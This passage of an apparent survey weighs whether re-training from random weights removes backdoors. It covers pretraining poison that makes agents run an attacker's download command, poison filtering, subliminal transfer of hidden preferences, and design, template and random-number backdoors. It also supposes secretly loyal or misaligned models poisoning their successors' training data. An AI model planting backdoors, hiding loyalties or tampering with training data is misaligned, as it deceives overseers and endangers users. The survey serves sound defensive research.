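Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish, which is easy to teach, and measured it before any post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behaviour closer to what a developer would fear, a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models of three sizes from random weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then post-trained each model on only clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands.

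One trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain anyway, a file path with a certain company's name in it. The other was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 triggered prompts and let it answer each one 32 times. Their main attack success rate is the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 answers contained the harmful command. The table also gives the share of all single answers that contained it. The figures are averages over three seeds, in per cent:

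| Model size | Ordinary text, any of 32 | Ordinary text, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Results varied widely by seed. With the ordinary trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. But the average rose with model size for both triggers, and models trained without poisoned data never issued the command.

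Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 30.2% of the time after pre-training and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, because by then the model had learned how an agent issues commands. Normal testing would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one, and after post-training the poisoned models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without a trigger.

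Graf and colleagues found almost the opposite for a different kind of planted behaviour. They made small models favour one brand over its competitor, with no trigger involved. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poison at the same 0.1% rate raised the preference by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. The two teams' results may differ because ordinary conversations affect how a model compares products, whereas no clean example contains the trigger, so post-training does not discourage the response to it. This is only a guess, since the teams also used different models and fine-tuning data.

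### Why the two results differ

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. They also tried much smaller amounts, mostly with one run each. In every run where poison made up 0.01% of the text or less, the final success rate on their main tests was 1.4% or lower, even when one success in 32 answers was enough to count. Five of those runs used exactly 250 poisoned documents, and all five ended at 0%.

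Souly and colleagues' documents were longer, though, averaging 1,680 tokens, while the rates that Hu and colleagues give imply about 200. The fairer comparison is with Hu and colleagues' run on 2,500 documents, which had slightly more poisoned text in total than the 250 long ones. The 250 long documents made all of Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, while the 2,500 short ones made the 4-billion-weight agent issue the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, and in 0.07% of single answers.

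The 250-document result does not carry over to a specific harmful action that has to survive post-training. It is unclear whether such an action also depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. With 50,000 documents, the success rate was 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens and 0.8% in the 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion. That looks like dilution, but success in three runs of the larger model at the 0.1% rate varied from 3.8% to 20.0%, so single runs are not enough to tell.

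A rate of 0.07% is still unsafe, because an agent that met the trigger a million times would issue the command about 700 times. The success rate also rose with model size in all the main tests, and the largest model was tiny by current standards.

### Whether a new run meets the same poison

The coding model that weakens password checks for one project name could have acquired its backdoor in two ways. The company that made the weights may have trained it in on purpose, using private data. In that case re-training works as its advocates promise, because a new model trained on public text will almost certainly not have the backdoor.

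If a stranger planted the backdoor through public web pages, the new developer may well download the same pages. Deleting the pages from the web would not prevent this, because collections of training text include old copies. DCLM's makers, for example, selected their data from everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023. A developer who doesn't know how the backdoor got in should assume that the new data could introduce it again.

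Re-training is therefore most useful when the developer chooses the new data, filters them and records what they contain. The finance researchers who trained only on text from before 2000 succeeded because they could state exactly what they wanted to exclude and could exclude it by date, a simple rule that few developers have.

### What filters catch

Every large training set goes through filters already, and they remove a great deal. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider had added to somebody else's web page, in a comment section, would reach a finished training set. They simulated this on saved pages and posted nothing on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

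0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A page picked at random has about a 0.13% chance of carrying an outsider's text into the training set. This estimate multiplies the share of pages with comments by the chance that the added text survives conversion to plain text and the chance that the page then passes the filters used for Olmo 3. It may be too high, since many sites have protections that a saved copy doesn't show.

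The filters rejected about 94% of the pages that reached them, but they were designed to catch bad English and low quality rather than poison. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues suggest filters that take into account where text comes from. A developer could remove comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different dates and flag additions.

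*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering can work when it has a definite target. The researchers wanted models that knew little about biological weapons, so they trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, with and without text on related subjects. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions used a small classifier to choose which of these to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did badly on questions about the subject, even after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about it. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

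O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well on tendencies as on knowledge. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can arise without such documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fits this pattern. The researchers added text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, and found that also filtering out existing discussions of AI brought further gains too small to justify the effort.

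If that distinction is right, filtering is poorly suited to removing social bias but in principle well suited to removing a backdoor, because the link between a trigger and an action comes from particular documents. But O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove, whereas someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no keywords to start from. Hu and colleagues also found that poison in ordinary prose worked better than poison with a conspicuous format that a filter could recognise.

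Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison. But in their own results, cutting the poison by 90%, from 0.1% of the text to 0.01%, lowered the success rate with the rare trigger from 20.0% to 0.8%, so even an imperfect filter could have made a large difference in that case. A filter has less room for error against a simple backdoor. If there were 2,500 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, catching 90% would still leave 250, which was enough for the backdoor to work. The filter would have to catch 96% to get down to 100, which was not enough.

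A developer can make a filter for training data stricter than a detector that checks users' requests. Wrongly blocking one request in ten would make a product unusable, but O'Brien and colleagues discarded almost one document in twelve without measurable harm.

### What filtering costs

The computing needed to filter training data is cheap, but the expert knowledge costs more. The whole filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The keyword list came from an existing collection of 24,453 documents. That collection and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

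Strict filters also leave less text. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered collection, keeps about 1% of the original crawl. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that this loss of text eventually makes models worse. They applied five common filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens and trained models of several sizes on each version until more training stopped helping. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with 330 million weights or more eventually did best with the unfiltered text.

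This result is not yet a practical objection for someone re-training as a defence. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the whole crawl might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a million times what Olmo 3 32B needed. They also judged the models by how well they predicted ordinary text, a measure that would not reveal a backdoor. But the result means the largest developers may have a growing incentive to filter less.

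Filters can also introduce bias. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied four common filters to sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a widely used list of sexual words accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so that figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate. The researchers did not train any models on the filtered text, but a developer who re-trains to remove a bias against a group could easily end up with a model trained on less text about that group.

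### Why a record matters

No filter catches everything, so it helps to keep a complete copy of the training data. Suppose the developer of the new coding model discovers, a year later, that the model writes weak password checks when it sees one particular project name. With the copy, the developer can search for the name, find the documents responsible, see where they came from, and look for others from the same source. Without it, the developer can't tell whether the fault came from the web, a supplier or an employee, and training another model might bring it back.

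*BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi language models, describes a family of defences that find and remove poisoned examples before the developer re-trains the model. These defences require the suspect training set as well as the model, and some also require a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can't use them, and *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data.

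The record of the training data has to be hard to alter, because an insider who can poison the data may also be able to edit the record. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on the danger of AI systems with secret loyalties, recommends that companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way, to help filter the data before training and guide inspections of the finished model. The note's author suspects, based on an impression rather than a survey, that the leading AI companies currently only inspect the finished model.

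Publishing the record would let outsiders check the developer's claims, which they can't do with most open weights today. But Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could study a published list of sources and filters and adapt the poison to get past them. A developer worried about this could show the full record to an independent auditor and publish only a summary.

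## What a new model can inherit from text written by older models

A developer who filters web pages and records where each one came from may still train the new model largely on text that older models wrote. The new model can then learn the older models' visible faults. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can also pick up another model's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them. Starting from new random weights weakens this effect in some experiments and makes no difference in others.

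### Why developers train on model-written text

High-quality web text is becoming scarce, and collecting more ordinary pages helps less and less. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes two ways to address this. Developers can ask a large model to write textbooks and stories from nothing, which is expensive and passes on the large model's biases and gaps. They now more often have a small model rewrite existing pages, for example as questions and answers.

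In DatologyAI's tests, a model with 8 billion weights was trained on a mixture that was 40% rewritten text. After 23.2 billion tokens, it performed as well as the same design trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result, but even half that saving would be hard for a team with a tight budget to turn down. The rewriting doesn't need a large model, since one with 3 billion weights rewrote text almost as well as one with 8 billion.

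Arcee's Trinity Large shows how much model-written text can go into a model trained from scratch. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI's roughly 8 trillion machine-written tokens consisted of about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token collection prepared for the model, they made up about 40% of it. Arcee trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion tokens, which would then have included roughly 7 trillion written by models.

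The report doesn't name the models that wrote the text, or the "stronger teacher models" that wrote some of the post-training examples. Arcee's customers had refused to use Chinese weights, but they can't tell from the report whether a Chinese model wrote some of the text.

Some of the faults a new model can inherit this way are visible in the text itself. If the company with the biased reference letters has its old model write sample letters to train the new one, it can at least find the bias by reading them.

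### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though reading the text would not reveal it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a Qwen model.

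Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher generates moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) put it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

A simplified version shows why. Let w be the shared starting weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are w + d. For any input, d changes the model's outputs by about J · d, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student reduces its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its first step is

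s = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η · |J · d|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the trait, whether the input is about cats or numbers.

The argument fails if the student has different starting weights. Its errors then reflect every difference between the two models, and a weight change that makes one model like cats has no particular connection to cats in a model whose weights are arranged differently. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of traits in their tests between models with different starting weights. If that held generally, new random starting weights would protect a new model from hidden traits of this kind, even if an untrustworthy model had written its training text.

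### A test with different starting weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found that the rule doesn't hold. They used small models with well-documented training, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million weights and of OLMo with 1 billion, which let them pair teachers and students that differed in starting weights, the order or choice of training text, size, or design.

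The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", always completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. After a filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the lists. They measured the probability that the student would give the teacher's animal as the next word, averaged over 50 openings that the teacher had not seen.

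Training on any numbers can shift a small model's answers, so the researchers also used the same settings to train control students on numbers that the teacher's original model had generated without the added preference. The gain is the student's probability minus its matching control's. Tang and colleagues also counted the students that scored higher than every one of the 30 to 56 controls for the same animal and pair of models. The table gives the share of students that did so and, for those students only, the gain in percentage points.

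| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
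| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different designs | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

To find out how many students would beat every control by luck, the researchers randomly reassigned the control labels 20,000 times. For Pythia pairs with different starting weights and data order, 95% of these shuffles gave 586 successes or fewer. The actual number was 5,010 out of 26,879, so luck does not explain the transfer.

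The transfer is also far weaker than between copies of the same model. The medians understate the difference because they leave out the 81% of students in the "both different" row that failed to beat every control. But the 0.8-point median combines very different results, with medians ranging from 0.4 points for pigs to 5.6 for dogs. The untrained Pythia models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 points can be a large relative increase. In the most extreme run, a student with different starting weights gained 61.1 points.

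The two model families also gave different results on whether different starting weights protect against transfer. In Pythia, sharing starting weights clearly strengthened transfer. If a developer re-trains with the old seed and lets the old model write some of the text, the new model may therefore inherit more than it would with a new seed. In OLMo, sharing starting weights made no detectable difference unless teacher and student were the same finished model.

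### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

New starting weights gave no consistent protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes a passage, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for an animal and compared each student with one whose teacher had not been given the preference. Among the Pythia models with 160 million weights, every student acquired some of the preference, and students built from the teacher's own model did not consistently acquire more of it than the others. The preference also passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some from the Qwen family.

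A preference passes from teacher to student partly because a teacher model that has a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many places, even when the passage never mentions one, and the student copies that probability. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point, the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation, and almost nothing then passed from the Pythia model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million.

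Tang and colleagues also made artificial number lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, with the numbers in random order. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, these lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A student may not need the teacher's arrangement of weights to learn from frequencies, which may explain why some of the effect transfers between different models.

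### What the experiments leave open

The study used small models with toy preferences, mostly for animals. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general language ability. The students had also finished at least part of their pre-training before they were trained on the teacher's numbers. The study did not pre-train a model from random weights on a teacher's text, which would have been closer to what Arcee did.

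It is unclear whether that difference makes inheritance more or less likely. A pre-training run can include trillions of model-written tokens, but they are mixed with human text and may come from several models with different quirks. Text seen very early in training may have little effect. In the tests with probabilities, a student taken from step 2,000 of its 143,000 pre-training steps acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with strong preferences. But by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through, the student could acquire a preference.

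*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training adapters. That would be reassuring for pre-training, which doesn't use them, but Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in Pythia by training all the weights.

Hadley and Gultepe give the best recent defence of the shared-weights account in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026). They reasoned that random noise in a model's weights would obscure any meaningful connection between cats and certain numbers, such as cats having nine lives, but would create more accidental connections specific to that model, which teacher and student could share. They added noise to a model, used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, and found that transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

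This is good evidence that accidental connections matter between copies of one model, though noise might also make a model easier to change with any fine-tuning. Hadley and Gultepe go further and conclude that teacher and student must share starting weights, but they didn't test pairs with different starting weights, and Tang and colleagues' results contradict that conclusion. Both studies' results could be explained by two routes, a strong one through accidental connections that only copies share and a usually weaker one through patterns that any model can learn.

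### Ordinary prose

Rewritten web pages are prose, so experiments with prose are closer to Trinity's case than experiments with lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Students trained on the paraphrases chose their teacher's favourite more often than students of a neutral teacher did, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins, 11.1 for eagles, and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves. The gain for owls could have been due to chance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a successful replication with tigers on Llama 3.1 8B.

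Prose can also carry a preference to an unrelated model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for a country, religion or politician passed between model families through short, ordinary answers that did not openly mention it. Students trained on clean answers showed almost no such preference. Aden-Ali and colleagues have also reported transfer between families, though in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) describe it as weak.

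Jürß and Liò's analysis suggests why prose carries a bias between model families more easily than numbers do. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the list for a clean model's answer, and averaged the differences. For answers that GPT-4.1 wrote under instructions to love the United Kingdom, the words closest to this average included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". The answers sounded British as a group, though no single one revealed the preference. Any model trained on web text has learned what those words have in common, so starting from new random weights probably offers little protection here.

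### Finding a hidden trait

A developer can use the same averaging to look for a hidden preference before training. Jürß and Liò compared each dataset with a large vocabulary and checked whether any of the 20 closest terms related to the hidden preference. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they had clean answers from the same teacher and 0.46 when they used other models' answers. It identifies the topic but not whether the text favours or opposes it. They also tested only datasets entirely from a biased teacher, whereas a real collection would mix many sources.

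Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights, without knowing what it is. They have the suspect teacher write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each, and record how the weights change. A skill such as coding should matter much more in some datasets than in others, while a hidden trait should affect all of them about equally. For any direction of change, they calculate

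inconsistency = variance across datasets / (mean across datasets)²

Suppose training on three datasets moves the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in one direction, and by 5, 1 and 3 units in a second. The inconsistency is 0.007 for the first direction and 0.30 for the second, so the first is the better candidate for a hidden trait, even though its changes are smaller on average. The researchers then amplify the change in that direction and see what the model starts to mention. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the model brought up the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability.

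The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and Egan and colleagues designed it for students that share the teacher's base weights. A developer with access to those weights could still use the method to screen a teacher before it generates text for a new model.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to recover a written instruction that reflects the hidden trait. The method also worked on the kind of data Aden-Ali and colleagues studied, whose effects carry over from one model to another.

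Testing the finished student for one suspected trait is less reliable. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training on a teacher's output raised the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, training on the output of a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". A developer should therefore test for related preferences as well. This probably also applies when the student and teacher have different starting weights, although all the students in the study shared their teacher's.

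### Whether a compromised model could corrupt its successor

Some researchers worry that if a company uses a secretly loyal model to write training text for its successor, the new model might inherit the loyalty and pass it on to later ones. This would be more serious than inheriting a favourite animal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Lamerton and Roger's audits showed that such a loyalty can be hard to find by questioning the model.

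This is only an argument, because none of the experiments above passed a secret loyalty from one generation to the next. A loyalty is also more complicated than a preference, because the model has to recognise when it can help the actor and choose what to do. Faint patterns in unrelated text may not be enough to teach that, particularly to a model with different starting weights.

The argument is stronger if the old model tampers with the training on purpose. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI agents among those who might poison training data, alongside states, insiders and terrorist organisations. A model that writes or selects millions of documents could add harmful examples directly, without relying on subliminal learning. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a simple backdoor. Starting from new random weights does not protect against poisoned data, so a developer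 who discards a model out of distrust should not let it write, rewrite or select the training text for its replacement.

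## Faults in model design, code and random numbers that survive new weights

A developer can start from random weights, filter poisoned documents out of the training text, keep older models away from it, and still end up with a model that has a backdoor. Researchers have found ways to plant backdoors through the network's design, the code that trains it and the random numbers that start it off, all of which developers often copy from strangers. One of these experiments is also the best direct evidence for re-training, because re-training completely removed two backdoors stored in the weights.

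### Three backdoors and a full re-training

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared three attacks on small image classifiers. All three used the same trigger, a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the corner of a picture, and were meant only to make the classifier give a wrong answer. BadNets poisons the training pictures, so that training puts the backdoor in the classifier's weights. Handcrafted edits the weights of a finished classifier. The paper's own attack changes only the design, which is the file that lists the network's layers and the connections between them.

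They tested each backdoor under three conditions. In direct use, the victim runs the attacker's classifier unchanged on the small images of CIFAR-10. In fine-tuning, the victim further trains a classifier for German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. In re-training, the victim keeps the model's design, replaces every weight with a random value, and trains on clean photographs of 12 celebrities.

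| Backdoor | Accuracy in direct use | The same with the trigger | After fine-tuning | After re-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| BadNets (weights) | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded gradually | Gone |
| Handcrafted (weights) | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Design | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remained | Remained |

The figures for direct use are the best of 50 attempts for each attack, since an attacker could choose which classifier to publish. For the re-training test, the researchers trained 50 models per attack. After re-training, the trigger had no more effect on models that had once contained BadNets or Handcrafted than on unattacked models. When the backdoor was in the design, the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. The paper also gives a tenfold drop for the same faces. In one set of examples, the re-trained model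 identified four celebrities as Will Smith when the checkerboard was in the picture.

The backdoor in the model's design also survived re-training on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of German traffic signs. The models were small, and all the experiments together took less than seven days on one gaming graphics card.

### Why new weights make no difference

In simplified form, a network with a backdoor in its design computes

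output = F(x, w) + B(x)

where x is the input, w stands for the weights and F is the ordinary network. B is a fixed calculation that gives roughly zero for ordinary inputs and a large value when the trigger is present. Training changes w and nothing else. The developer can draw new weights and train them on new data for a different task, and B will respond to the trigger as before.

The attack can fail if B often reacts to ordinary pictures, because training can then teach the rest of the network to cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also searched automatically for such designs, but found only weak backdoors, which fine-tuning removed. The version of the paper they published in 2023 adds a test in which the trigger made a re-trained classifier choose one particular class every time. That required an unusual final layer, which they think an inspector would spot more easily.

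Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed most of the remaining limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*. They showed how to build a backdoor of this kind for any trigger pattern and proved that it works whatever values the weights take. All 12 types they tried on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 100%, and half added nine lines of code or fewer.

They also trained clean and backdoored versions of the same design from the same seed. Because B was exactly zero on all the training pictures, it did not affect the corrections, and the finished weights were identical to the last bit. A comparison of weights like the one in the Naver dispute would show 100% similarity and fail to detect the backdoor.

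### Inspecting the design

An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive re-training has to put it where an inspector can look for it. The backdoor must read something whose meaning doesn't depend on the weights. Once a picture has passed through a few newly trained layers, the attacker can't know what each number represents. The backdoor therefore has to read the raw input, the final output, or the output of a part whose weights stay fixed. Most designs use these in only a few places.

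Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with a direct path from the input to the output. That rule would miss one of Langford and colleagues' backdoors, which reads only the classifier's final scores, so an inspector has to check both ends of the network.

People often miss backdoors in code when they have little time to review it. Langford and colleagues gave 11 participants from a university computer science department two minutes to look for a backdoor in the code of a design. They found it 37% of the time, and wrongly suspected harmless code in 40% of their reviews of clean designs. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and a careful developer would spend longer than two minutes. In January 2024 they also tested two chatbots on six backdoors. Google's Bard identified about half of them, and GPT-3.5 found almost none. Both models are now obsolete, so the test is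 a poor guide to what an automated review could find today.

A developer can also interfere with a backdoor without finding it. Langford and colleagues added one trainable layer before the network and another after it. The front layer changes the picture in a way the attacker can't predict, so the usual trigger reaches the network altered and the attacker no longer knows what would set off the backdoor. The backdoor is still there, but this method disrupted the ones they tested with little loss of accuracy.

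### Later attacks, and suspicious files in public

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes further ways to tamper with a design. An attacker can rig an automated design search to select vulnerable designs. Other attacks alter the software that converts a finished network into the form in which it runs. The developer's own code then looks clean, and only the converted file contains the extra branch.

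The survey also reports that a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues of all kinds in 51,700 models. Some of these issues were branches that resemble design backdoors. Childress and colleagues say no public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate any of these branches, but elsewhere they call some of the same findings confirmed, which the evidence does not support.

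### Whether this extends to language models

The evidence for text is much thinner. In *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, Miah and Bi (2024) tested classifiers, although the title refers to large language models. Their backdoor adds random noise to the model's internal signals when a common word such as "Mike" appears. They put it into a tiny model of about 500,000 weights and trained the model from random values. In one version, the trigger cut accuracy at sorting financial tweets into 20 topics from 78% to 7%. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92% to 69%, partly because a random answer to a two-way question is right half the time. These numbers are rough. Every accuracy they report for this model on the tweets is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which suggests they tested it on only about 60 tweets.

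None of these experiments re-trained a model that writes text. Some crude design backdoors would probably survive re-training in such a model, because words enter and leave it in a form that fixed code can read. That code could detect a particular word and replace the answer with a prepared one. But weakening the password check in whatever program a user requests takes an understanding of programming, which is in the learned weights. The coding model's fault is therefore less likely to come from a design backdoor than from a backdoor in its weights or training data.

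In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) achieve subtler effects in models that work with both pictures and text. When the trigger appears, their backdoor pushes the model's internal state in a direction that favours, for instance, a particular brand. They calculate that direction from the trained weights, and it would probably represent something else in a re-trained model, so this backdoor would be unlikely to survive.

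*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes another attack on language models, in which the model's design lets one user read or control the answers to other users' requests when a server processes them together. This attack seems more likely to survive retraining because moving data between requests doesn't depend on what the weights encode.

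Language models come with a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the instructions and the user's request into the text that the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a tampered template can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights, and can get past Hugging Face's security scans. A developer who re-trains the model but reuses the tampered template keeps the fault.

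### Backdoors through random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied what a dishonest training company could hide from a customer. In their example, a bank orders a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly sells applicants a service that alters a few insignificant digits of an application so that the classifier approves it. The paper defines two kinds of undetectability:

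- Black-box undetectability: someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.
- White-box undetectability: someone who has the complete model, including its weights and training data, can't tell in any practical amount of time whether the company trained it honestly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if it is, gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester would practically never produce a valid signature by luck. The attacker can also build the network so that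 fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. But someone who reads the model may notice the signature check, and a developer who replaces both the design and the weights removes it.

White-box undetectability is much stronger, and the proofs cover only simple models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

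Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, while the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ stay fixed. The dishonest company runs exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but it draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret pattern to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. When every term changes sign, the total does too, which turns a refusal into an approval.

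The bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell these random numbers from genuine ones, and cryptographers believe that problem is too hard for any computer. Goldwasser and colleagues use a different unproved assumption to prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones.

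In both kinds of model, the backdoor is in random numbers that the attacker leaves unchanged. An ordinary network also starts from random numbers, but training changes all of them, and nobody has proved that a backdoor of this kind would survive. The paper calls the result a proof of concept. The risk is still theoretical for someone re-training a language model, but it is easy to avoid. The attack works only if the attacker controls the random numbers, so the developer should draw them with a trusted generator and refuse "random" starting weights from anyone else. A customer who pays another company to do the training can supply the numbers, or several parties can generate them jointly in a way that is safe as long as one of them is honest.

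### The order of the data, and the training code

An attacker who can't change any training examples may still be able to choose their order. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which Shumailov and others planted backdoors this way. Suppose a poisoned example would have moved two weights by (1, −2). A batch of two genuine examples that would move them by (3, −1) and (−1, −3) has the same effect, because the average of those changes is (1, −2). Since every document is genuine, the developer would need a record of the documents' order, as well as the documents themselves, to find the cause.

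An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the training code. Langford and colleagues list earlier work that planted backdoors through the loss function, which calculates the model's error, and through augmentation, the step that crops, rotates or recolours training pictures. In both cases the stored data can be clean, because the code changes what the model learns from them during training.

Even honest teams overlook faults in training code, such as the bug that disabled one of Arcee's safeguards. Someone who wanted to hide a change would choose one with less visible effects.

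### What a second training run could show

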